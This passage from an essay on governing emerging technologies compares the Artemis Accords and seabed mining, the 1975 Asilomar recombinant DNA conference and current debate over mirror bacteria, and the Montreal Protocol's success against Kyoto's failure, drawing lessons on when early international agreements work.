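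In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The Accords provide for safety zones and state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. In April 2026 the American delegate told a UN committee that 61 countries had signed. Vietnam's signature on 28 October brought the number to 78, according to *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). China and Russia have not signed and plan a lunar base of their own.

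A UN working group is trying to settle the question among all the countries involved. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* transcribes the debate that the group's parent body held in April 2026, just after an American-led crew had flown around the Moon. The American delegate said the existing law was effective and no further binding agreements were needed. Greece suggested learning from the Seabed Authority and the Antarctic system, and the Czech delegate wanted non-appropriation and benefit sharing to remain central.

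The working group will produce a set of recommended principles. The main part of the UN space office's *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* covers ideas on which members seemed to agree "in general terms", followed by additional wording that they had not yet discussed in detail. According to a UN transcript from later in the same session, the group aims for consensus by 2027.

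The United States has moved from objecting to the seabed regime to acting outside it. By early 2025 the Authority had issued exploration contracts but had not agreed on rules for commercial mining. That April President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond national waters. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been exploring under the Authority's contracts, applied through an American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. The Authority's secretary-general and the Chinese government objected. The United States never joined the convention, so it has not broken a promise to follow the mining rules, but critics argue that the common-heritage principle now binds every country.

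The stakes have changed since 1994. Batteries have raised interest in nickel and cobalt, and Washington wants supplies that China does not control. Knowledge of the dangers of mining has also grown, though it remains patchy. Scientists worry that mining would destroy slow-growing habitats and spread clouds of sediment, and more than 30 governments now favour a pause or a ban. The Authority's members have to deal with the pressure to mine and the pressure to hold off at the same time.

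### Early or cheap?

| Rule | Year settled | What the countries able to act gave up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new claims in Antarctica | 1959 | The chance to strengthen a claim | Still in force |
| No nuclear weapons stationed in space | 1967 | Weapons inferior to ordinary missiles | No breach |
| No national claims on the Moon | 1967 | A prize that either side might have lost | No claims, but a dispute over extracted resources |
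| Shared management of the Moon's resources | 1979 | Unknown future profits and control | Main space powers stayed out |
| Seabed mining rules | 1982 | Expected profits, technology and control | Rewritten in 1994 |
| No mining in Antarctica | 1991 | Minerals too expensive to extract | Still in force |

All six rules came before commercial extraction or deployment, and two of them failed to win over the countries that mattered. Those two failures count against the simplest version of the veil of uncertainty. Governments quarrelled over profits from nodules and lunar minerals before anyone was selling the nodules or could reach the minerals. Nobody knew whether there would be any profit, but governments quarrelled because they could already guess who would have the ships and rockets.

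What governments expect to lose, immediately or later, explains the pattern better. The Moon Agreement would have required no immediate sacrifice from the United States in 1979, seven years after its last Moon landing. Its opponents worried about what an undefined regime might take from them decades later. Antarctica's minerals raised the same question, but the governments involved expected so little from mining that they could give it up entirely.

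The seabed is the closest case to a controlled comparison, because the place and most of the countries stayed the same between 1982 and 1994. Industrial countries joined once profits looked distant, but negotiators had also removed the terms those countries disliked most, so the change in prospects cannot fully explain why they joined. Lower expectations probably made the bargain easier for both sides, since developing countries were giving up a share of something that now looked less valuable.

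Timing still seems to have mattered for claims to the Moon. In 1966 both superpowers could imagine losing the race, but three years later only the United States could land a crew. Had the countries negotiated then, the United States might still have renounced territory, as it had in Antarctica, but the Senate would have had concrete territory at stake to discuss. The Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, came after seven countries had already made claims, and it succeeded by asking none of them to withdraw those claims.

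### Did vague terms only postpone the dispute?

The unanimous 1966 agreement on outer space largely left open who may profit from its resources. Its vague language let governments promise to share benefits without deciding how much, so the unanimity was less impressive than it looked. A UN working group is now discussing the question, sixty years after Brazil and others raised it. Meanwhile, four countries have passed laws and 78 have signed a text that favours one answer. This is a mild form of lock-in, and it has happened before anyone has mined anything in space.

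The delay still helped. No government has claimed part of the Moon, and every side in the mining dispute appeals to the same treaty. A more precise treaty might not have worked better. The seabed negotiators spent nine years writing detailed rules for an industry that did not exist, and the industrial countries rejected much of the result. Chester Ward's complaint about writing a highway code before seeing a car applies better to those rules, in Part XI, than to the space treaty that worried him.

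Antarctica's negotiators left a gap on minerals too, but they also set up regular meetings of a small group of governments that could fill it. The group needed two attempts, even though it had only 20 voting members when it adopted the minerals convention, compared with 110 members on the UN space committee today, and had three decades of practice in working together.

Governments can also agree on clear terms for a short time. The United States and its partners did this with Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, a subject Rusk wanted to keep out of the space treaty. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later, when they knew more about the business. According to *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, a post from the research group Forethought,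 the temporary terms helped bring in other countries. The post recommends similar expiry dates for institutions that govern advanced AI.

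## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

In the 1970s biologists made an agreement even more temporary than Intelsat's, without a treaty. In July 1974 a group of them asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique. Seven months later they replaced the halt with rules they expected to revise. The technique had not harmed anyone, and nobody knew whether it could.

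### What worried biologists in 1973

Biologists make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, using enzymes from bacteria that cut DNA at particular places. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut will join together. A biologist can use it to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene whenever it multiplies.

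Yi (2025) traces the worry about recombinant DNA to experiments by two of Paul Berg's graduate students at Stanford, Janet Mertz and John Morrow. Mertz wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson was himself involved in these events, because he later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and issued its rules on the technique.

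Some evidence was reassuring. Batches of polio vaccine had accidentally contained SV40, and records of several million recipients showed no sign of extra cancer. But nobody had data on bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

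### The Berg letter

Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids.

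The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Along with the halt, they called for an NIH committee to study the hazards and an international meeting early in 1975. Boyer and Cohen, the scientists with the clearest lead, both signed.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Researchers in this field had not always kept voluntary promises. A few years earlier, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis had persuaded his employer to share some hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a memorandum about handling them safely, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. The 1974 halt may have worked better because it was public and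 short, and because a scientist who defied it would have had trouble publishing the results.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 60 of those invited came from outside the United States, including five from the Soviet Union. Berg chose the final list. David Baltimore, another of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

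The scientists could not judge the danger without doing some of the experiments they had halted because of it. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, promoted a solution he called biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that they could study the hazard and an escape would do little harm.

The organisers then matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

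| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
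| High | Some work with disease-causing organisms | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria tested for their inability to spread |

They continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. They called all these classifications interim and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more.

The participants disagreed about how strict the rules should be. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, feared that legislators would turn any recommendations into law. Lewis, by contrast, wrote a minority report alone, asking for weakened viruses before anyone resumed certain work. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts and government agencies might hold the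 scientists responsible for accidents. Fredrickson thinks their warnings made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own.

Just before lunch on the last day, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen complained that he had not seen the final wording.

### Strict rules that loosened

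An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the full guidelines followed in July 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required testing the bacteria by feeding them to animals.

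By then the argument had moved beyond the scientists. Residents and some biologists in university towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, objected to the research, and members of Congress proposed laws to control it, but none passed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Fredrickson worked against rigid legislation. NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it funded most of the research and could withhold grants.

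In 1977, experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that ordinary laboratory work was unlikely to turn the standard strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous germ. NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978, and later experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

Rabitz expects early rules to be weak and to harden later without becoming stricter. The NIH rules started out strict and became looser. His theory concerns agreements between states, so the NIH rules do not refute it, but they show that early rules can change in substance when their drafters plan to revise them. Researchers also had good reason to collect evidence that would free them from expensive laboratories, and it might have been harder to tighten the rules if the evidence had supported doing so.

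### Why it was easy to agree

In 1974, the people who could do these experiments were few enough to fit in one conference centre. Many depended on the same funders. NIH also gave grants to some European laboratories, and Britain's Medical Research Council supported most of the leading British ones. Scientists could also check on one another without inspectors. Researchers get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so they had little reason to do a forbidden experiment in secret.

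Nobody had a product to withdraw, and the halt covered only part of the research for a few months. Like the temporary halt in the two-country example, it required little sacrifice, so it was worth having even though the danger might turn out to be small.

The case therefore supports early agreement, but it provides little evidence about the veil of uncertainty, because the scientists had a fair idea of who was ahead. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, attributes the success to the research community's shared norms and contrasts it with the later loss of consensus on editing the genes of human embryos.

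### What Asilomar left out

Berg and his fellow organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety. Critics mainly complain that this made agreement possible by leaving out the subjects people would have disagreed about. *Money and murder* (2025), an essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, makes this argument about commerce and weapons.

There was already commercial interest in recombinant DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in the spring of 1976. Fredrickson's list of Asilomar participants includes scientists from Merck, General Electric and other companies, but commercial use was not on the agenda. This omission mattered because NIH could cut off a university's grants but had no similar power over a private company.

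The omission of weapons was more serious. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, yet by the time of Asilomar it was setting up a secret programme to make more dangerous germs through genetic engineering. Vermeer does not class the genetic engineering of that period as a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and military applications. This matches how American policymakers treated it, but the Soviet government evidently saw it differently.

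The public had little say either. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the end. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the participants an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely by themselves. It asked them to extend the halt until the public could take part. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it. Much of the fight in Congress and the university towns over the next few years was about who should decide, a question the participants had put off.

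Berg answered such criticism by arguing that the other uses were still distant and that a meeting of a few days had to focus on immediate safety. He also thought the early caution had helped the technology succeed. Some scientists had the opposite regret and thought that raising the alarm had caused unnecessary trouble. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a *Distillations* magazine article for the fiftieth anniversary, describes Berg's reluctance to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

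When several hundred people met at Asilomar for the anniversary in February 2025, the organisers put biological weapons on the programme and invited more people from outside science. This was a concession to the critics, but it does not show that the first meeting could have handled those subjects. If the 1975 meeting had tried to settle patents and weapons as well as laboratory safety, it might have ended without any rules, and the Soviet delegates could hardly have discussed their country's secret weapons programme in front of reporters.

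### Mirror bacteria

The 2025 meeting also discussed mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. It could not evolve from existing life, because every kind of molecule would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

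Biologists warned about mirror life in 1992, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recounts, but little followed. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that the European Union, the United States and China had funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including the United States and China, published a warning in *Science* alongside a long technical report. They argued that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, might not respond to mirror-image molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria, and most antibiotics would not work against them. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through soil and water with little to stop them.

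A mirror bacterium would struggle to digest most natural food because much of it would have the wrong handedness for the bacterium's enzymes. The scientists answered that it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Their case is still an inference from how ordinary molecules and microbes behave. Researchers can test parts of it with mirror proteins, which tend to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. These properties also make mirror proteins promising as medicines.

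The scientists concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling new evidence showed that they were safe (quoted in World Health Organization, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). This is much stricter than the position at Asilomar, where weakened bacteria were the compromise that allowed work to resume. One reason for the difference is that someone could remove a mirror bacterium's built-in weakness, on purpose or by mistake, and there may be no way to recall the organism. The World Health Organization thinks treatments for people might be possible, but probably not for every species at risk.

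Researchers should lose little by holding off on mirror bacteria for now. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without them, so the WHO sees few benefits in making the organism. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, gave up a project to create a mirror cell. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

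### Who has acted since the warning

Several bodies have addressed mirror life, mostly by issuing advice. By March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board had called for a global forum to set "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. The board's *Mirror Life* also warns that progress could make the work cheaper and accessible to more people. The WHO published questions and answers on the subject in February 2026, and the US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, has set up a Mirror Life Policy Working Group, whose four leaders include the president of the European Research Council and the head of an institute in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The group has not yet published its recommendations.

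None of this binds a government. In October 2026, the French research agency's magazine, CNRS Le journal, described the 38 scientists as recommending a moratorium in its article *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, but that is still a request to fellow scientists.

It is difficult to decide which research to restrict. Experts consulted by the UK government in January 2025 wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything able to copy itself, according to the government's *Mirror life*. But a rule against only the finished organism might come too late. By the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings together scientists on the subject, was warning that two harmless-looking lines of research could together make such an organism possible. Some biologists are making ever larger mirror molecules, while others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch.

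Some scientists would therefore forbid mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the structures that build a cell's proteins. Such a ban would be safer but would give up more, because mirror ribosomes could also be a convenient way to manufacture medicines. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, argued for narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Biologists broadly agree that no one should create a living mirror cell, but they are unsure how far short of that research should stop. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that this kind of doubt makes cooperation harder.

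Waiting for concrete evidence is also riskier with mirror bacteria than it was with recombinant DNA. Biologists in the 1970s could test the danger with weakened bacteria and relax their rules step by step. The most convincing test of whether a mirror bacterium can spread would be to make one, so governments may have to decide while the danger is still theoretical.

### Do scientists' agreements predict those of states?

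At Asilomar, a Soviet delegate told the final session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. He may well have meant it, but his government was then starting a secret weapons programme. The scientists did agree on laboratory safety, but their agreement gave outsiders no information about what the Soviet state intended. Bohr's colleagues in the 1940s likewise agreed on much about controlling the atomic bomb, but their governments did not follow them.

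Scientists and states have different reasons to keep an agreement. A biologist who breaks a shared rule risks her grants and reputation, and she cannot get credit for the work without publishing it. A government can pay for secret work and keep the results, so it has less to fear from other governments and needs some form of verification before it trusts them. Asilomar is therefore better evidence about how to run a research field than about how to negotiate a treaty.

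A scientific consensus can still help governments agree by making clear how serious a danger is, and it can lead to rules in each country that do not depend on trust between them. For mirror life, public funders would be an obvious place to start, since they have paid for such work before. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, suggests that funders require grant applicants to assess the risks, and that international bodies then add the norm against making mirror organisms to their rules. A public funder's refusal to pay for such work would be stronger evidence of its government's position than signatures from the country's scientists.

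Mirror bacteria also differ from the Soviet germs in that a country that released them would probably endanger its own people and crops. This favours a treaty, because no government has an obvious advantage to protect. But a government that suspected a rival of building mirror bacteria might want to study them for defence, and a secret laboratory doing so could look much like one preparing an attack.

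## The ozone layer

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so biologists lose little by giving up the idea. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world when governments agreed to limit them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. A large industry had grown up around the chemicals, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that this is a bad time to act, because limiting the technology is already expensive and the evidence is still incomplete. Yet every country eventually joined the agreement, and they have phased out almost all of the chemicals.

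### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they have time to drift up into the stratosphere. Most last for decades, and some for more than a century.

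In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms form an oxygen molecule. This frees the chlorine atom, which can then destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

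Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, explains that a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into a reactive form, which rapidly destroys ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Nobody had predicted this, so the ozone hole was hard to interpret when scientists found it.

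### Science and diplomacy, 1974 to 2016

| Date | What scientists knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone | |
| 1978 | The theory has support, but forecasts of the loss vary widely | The United States bans most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | Nobody has confirmed a loss of ozone | The Vienna Convention promises research but sets no limits |
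| May 1985 | British scientists report a 40 per cent loss over Antarctica | |
| September 1987 | The cause of the hole is still in dispute | The Montreal Protocol requires cuts of half |
| March 1988 | An expert panel blames CFCs for the hole and finds losses elsewhere | The US Senate approves the protocol |
| June 1990 | A review has found Montreal's cuts too small | The London amendments require a full phase-out and create a fund |
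| October 2016 | Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases | The Kigali amendment limits them |

The public reacted to the 1974 paper faster than governments did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, reports that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". The 1978 ban still went ahead, and it cost little because most sprays worked well enough with other propellants. It removed a large share of CFC use in the United States, which had accounted for nearly half the world total.

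European governments thought the science too weak to justify such measures. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. While the Americans cut back, Europe overtook them as the main source of emissions.

For a few years the evidence seemed to favour the Europeans. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

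The United States returned to supporting international controls in 1983 and asked other countries to ban CFC sprays, as it had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its producers could have met for years because some of their plants were idle. Each side proposed a rule that would mainly burden the other. This suggests that both knew their own interests and were negotiating under little, if any, veil of uncertainty.

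The talks therefore produced only a framework. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information. But governments also agreed to keep negotiating towards a protocol. The paper on the ozone hole appeared two months later, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes, and by then governments had a forum and a timetable in place.

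### What governments knew at Montreal

In 1986 an assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. That year DuPont accepted the case for an international freeze. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and their eventual near-elimination.

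More than 60 countries, over half of them developing ones, met in Montreal on 8 September 1987. The Americans had proposed a 95 per cent cut in CFCs and the Europeans a freeze. The countries settled on a 50 per cent cut from 1986 levels by 1998, and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The agreement was signed on 16 September.

When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the danger was partly concrete. Chemists had confirmed the main reactions in laboratories, and computer models predicted serious ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. But nobody had established that ozone was declining worldwide, and the models could not explain the hole over Antarctica. Some scientists suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle. While the diplomats met, researchers were flying aircraft from Chile into the hole to test these explanations. Their first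 results, released two weeks after the signing, pointed to chlorine.

Governments had a clearer idea of who would bear the costs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments knew which were based in their countries. Equal percentage cuts were rather harsh on the United States, which had already made its cheapest reductions, while Europeans could still meet much of their target by replacing the CFCs in spray cans. Governments were less certain who would profit from the substitutes. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed them and that this explained Reagan's enthusiasm for cuts.

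The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost to the United States at 21 billion dollars, but this was an educated guess, because nobody was yet selling a good replacement for CFCs in refrigerators. DuPont had said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments therefore had reasonable estimates of all three stakes when they signed, but they were not certain of any. They also chose a cut that they could expect industry to achieve with known ways of reducing CFC use, and the deadline for the full 50 per cent cut was more than ten years away.

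### Did the ozone hole make the difference?

The ozone hole was as large as the continental United States and easy to picture. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes its discovery as spurring governments to move from the research programme agreed in Vienna to the limits agreed in Montreal. Maxwell and Weiner, who studied the British response, likewise thought the discovery transformed the politics of the talks.

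Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave a different account. He told a Senate committee that the Montreal Protocol was a preventive measure based on theories rather than proven harm (Benedick 2005). In a separate article, he dates the "smoking gun" linking CFCs to the ozone hole to March 1988, six months after the signing, and calls it unexpected.

Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy, puts more weight on the 1986 assessment and on a group of activist American officials. In his view, the most important cause of the 50 per cent cut was the officials' extreme opening demand, which they held for months against growing opposition at home and abroad. In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas credited a wider network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who drew attention to the threat and shaped the remedies. But the failure to agree on coral reefs showed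 that such networks are not enough by themselves.

The European Community did not change its position in 1985 or 1986 and was still pressing for a freeze in 1987, which suggests that the sight of the hole had not persuaded governments. Opinion moved quickly after the panel blamed CFCs in March 1988. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making them, and a year later the Community supported a complete phase-out. *Protecting the ozone*, a journal article from the period, reports that a heated worldwide argument over the protocol stopped abruptly after that winter's findings.

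The ozone hole probably helped indirectly before there was proof of the danger. DuPont cited it when it accepted a freeze, and it made the subject harder for politicians to ignore. Parson's explanation better fits the 50 per cent cut, which came before that proof, while the proof best explains the later phase-out of the remaining half.

### How the treaty changed the bargain

Several terms in the protocol, including its trade limits, changed what countries stood to gain or lose by joining. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force in January 1989, and later had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out still benefited from the thicker ozone layer, but it lost suppliers and customers, and its losses grew with each new member.

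The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members reduced the incentive to leave that broke up the treaty in Na and Shin's model. They also stopped producers from escaping the rules by moving to a non-member country, one of DuPont's main worries. The economist Scott Barrett gives trade limits and enforcement more credit for the protocol's success than Sunstein does. The threat to restrict trade was believable partly because members had little to lose by carrying it out, since CFCs were in a fairly short list of products that members could buy from one another.

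Developing countries had a stronger objection to the treaty. India and China pointed out that rich countries, with less than a quarter of the world's people, had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. Poorer countries were only beginning to buy refrigerators. The protocol allowed developing countries with low CFC consumption per person to delay their cuts for ten years and to increase their use in the meantime, up to a fixed limit.

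This delay was not enough for India and China, and neither signed in 1987. Their absence could have undone everyone else's cuts within a few decades. At the London meeting in 1990, richer members therefore created a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. They promised 160 million dollars over three years, plus 80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The American government had opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change.

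This was a side payment made after everybody could see who would otherwise lose. It was small compared with the benefits at stake, and factories and auditors could estimate the extra costs fairly well, so a country had less scope to exaggerate its needs than in Urpelainen's model. In November 2026, members agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund for the next three years, including 335 million unspent from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

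### Substitutes

Substitutes changed the cost of limiting CFCs more than any clause in the treaty did. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how DuPont and ICI first opposed binding limits, then supported them, and soon competed worldwide to sell replacements. Regulation had helped create this interest, because after 1978 American producers had less to lose from further limits and more reason to look for alternatives. A worldwide treaty could also open a worldwide market to them.

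DuPont's motives are less certain. CFCs earned the company little profit, and its reputation was at risk. It may also have expected to beat foreign producers at making the new chemicals. Whatever DuPont's reasons, the industry was less locked in to CFCs than its size suggested, because the same companies could make the replacements with similar skills and sell them to the same customers. Some users found even cheaper solutions. Electronics manufacturers, for example, discovered they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

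### Scheduled reassessment

The protocol requires its members to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Members can then tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide. The change binds every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

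Under the Montreal Protocol, members promised in 1987 to halve their CFC use. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls this approach "start and strengthen". At each stage, members had better evidence of the danger and more experience with substitutes, so they never had to estimate the whole cost in advance.

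The ozone rules changed greatly in substance, rather than only hardening as Rabitz expects. They went from no limits in 1985 to a complete ban five years later, and they forced an established industry to abandon its product. This is the strongest evidence against his theory among the cases so far. He could reply that substitutes made lock-in unusually weak and that the fund was a concession to countries that would otherwise have refused, but his theory would then explain less about when treaties work.

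The comparison with Antarctica suggests that ease of revision matters too. Every government with a vote must ratify a change to the Antarctic Treaty, whereas no single member can indefinitely block a tighter CFC schedule. States may hesitate to accept rules that others can change, as Reagan did over the seabed. In the ozone treaty, they let a majority change the rules, but only for a short list of chemicals.

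### Why not Kyoto?

Sunstein uses the ozone treaty to explain why the Kyoto Protocol failed to win American support. Both treaties followed a framework convention, and the danger of climate change was widely accepted when governments negotiated Kyoto in 1997. But American estimates of the country's gains and losses from the two treaties were almost opposite. The ozone figures are EPA estimates in 1985 dollars, and the climate figures are Sunstein's calculation, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

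| Effect on the United States (billions of dollars) | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, made alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, made alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The estimated ozone benefits are so large because the EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut. The EPA also gave substantial weight to people far in the future. A separate study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion and helped settle a dispute between the EPA and the White House budget office, which had resisted strict controls.

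On these figures, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if nobody else had. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by letting the others make the sacrifice. But acting alone would only have delayed the loss of ozone, because growth in other countries would have cancelled almost all of the American effort. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

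Many countries cut their CFC emissions before the Montreal Protocol required it, and by more than it required. Sunstein doubts that the treaty only required cuts they would have made anyway. Some governments cut because they expected a treaty, or because they learned about the danger and the substitutes during the negotiations. Others, including most developing countries, would have had little reason to cut without the fund and the promise that other countries would do the same.

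Kyoto offered the United States a much worse deal. The country would have had to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level while they were rising. Russia promised only to stay at its 1990 level, though economic collapse had already reduced its emissions to about 70 per cent of that. Germany's emissions had also fallen because industry in the former East Germany had shrunk. China and India accepted no limits, so the expected benefit was small. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by 0.03 °C by 2100. Prominent studies also projected that climate change would harm the United States less than most other countries. Even before the talks finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or leave out developing countries.

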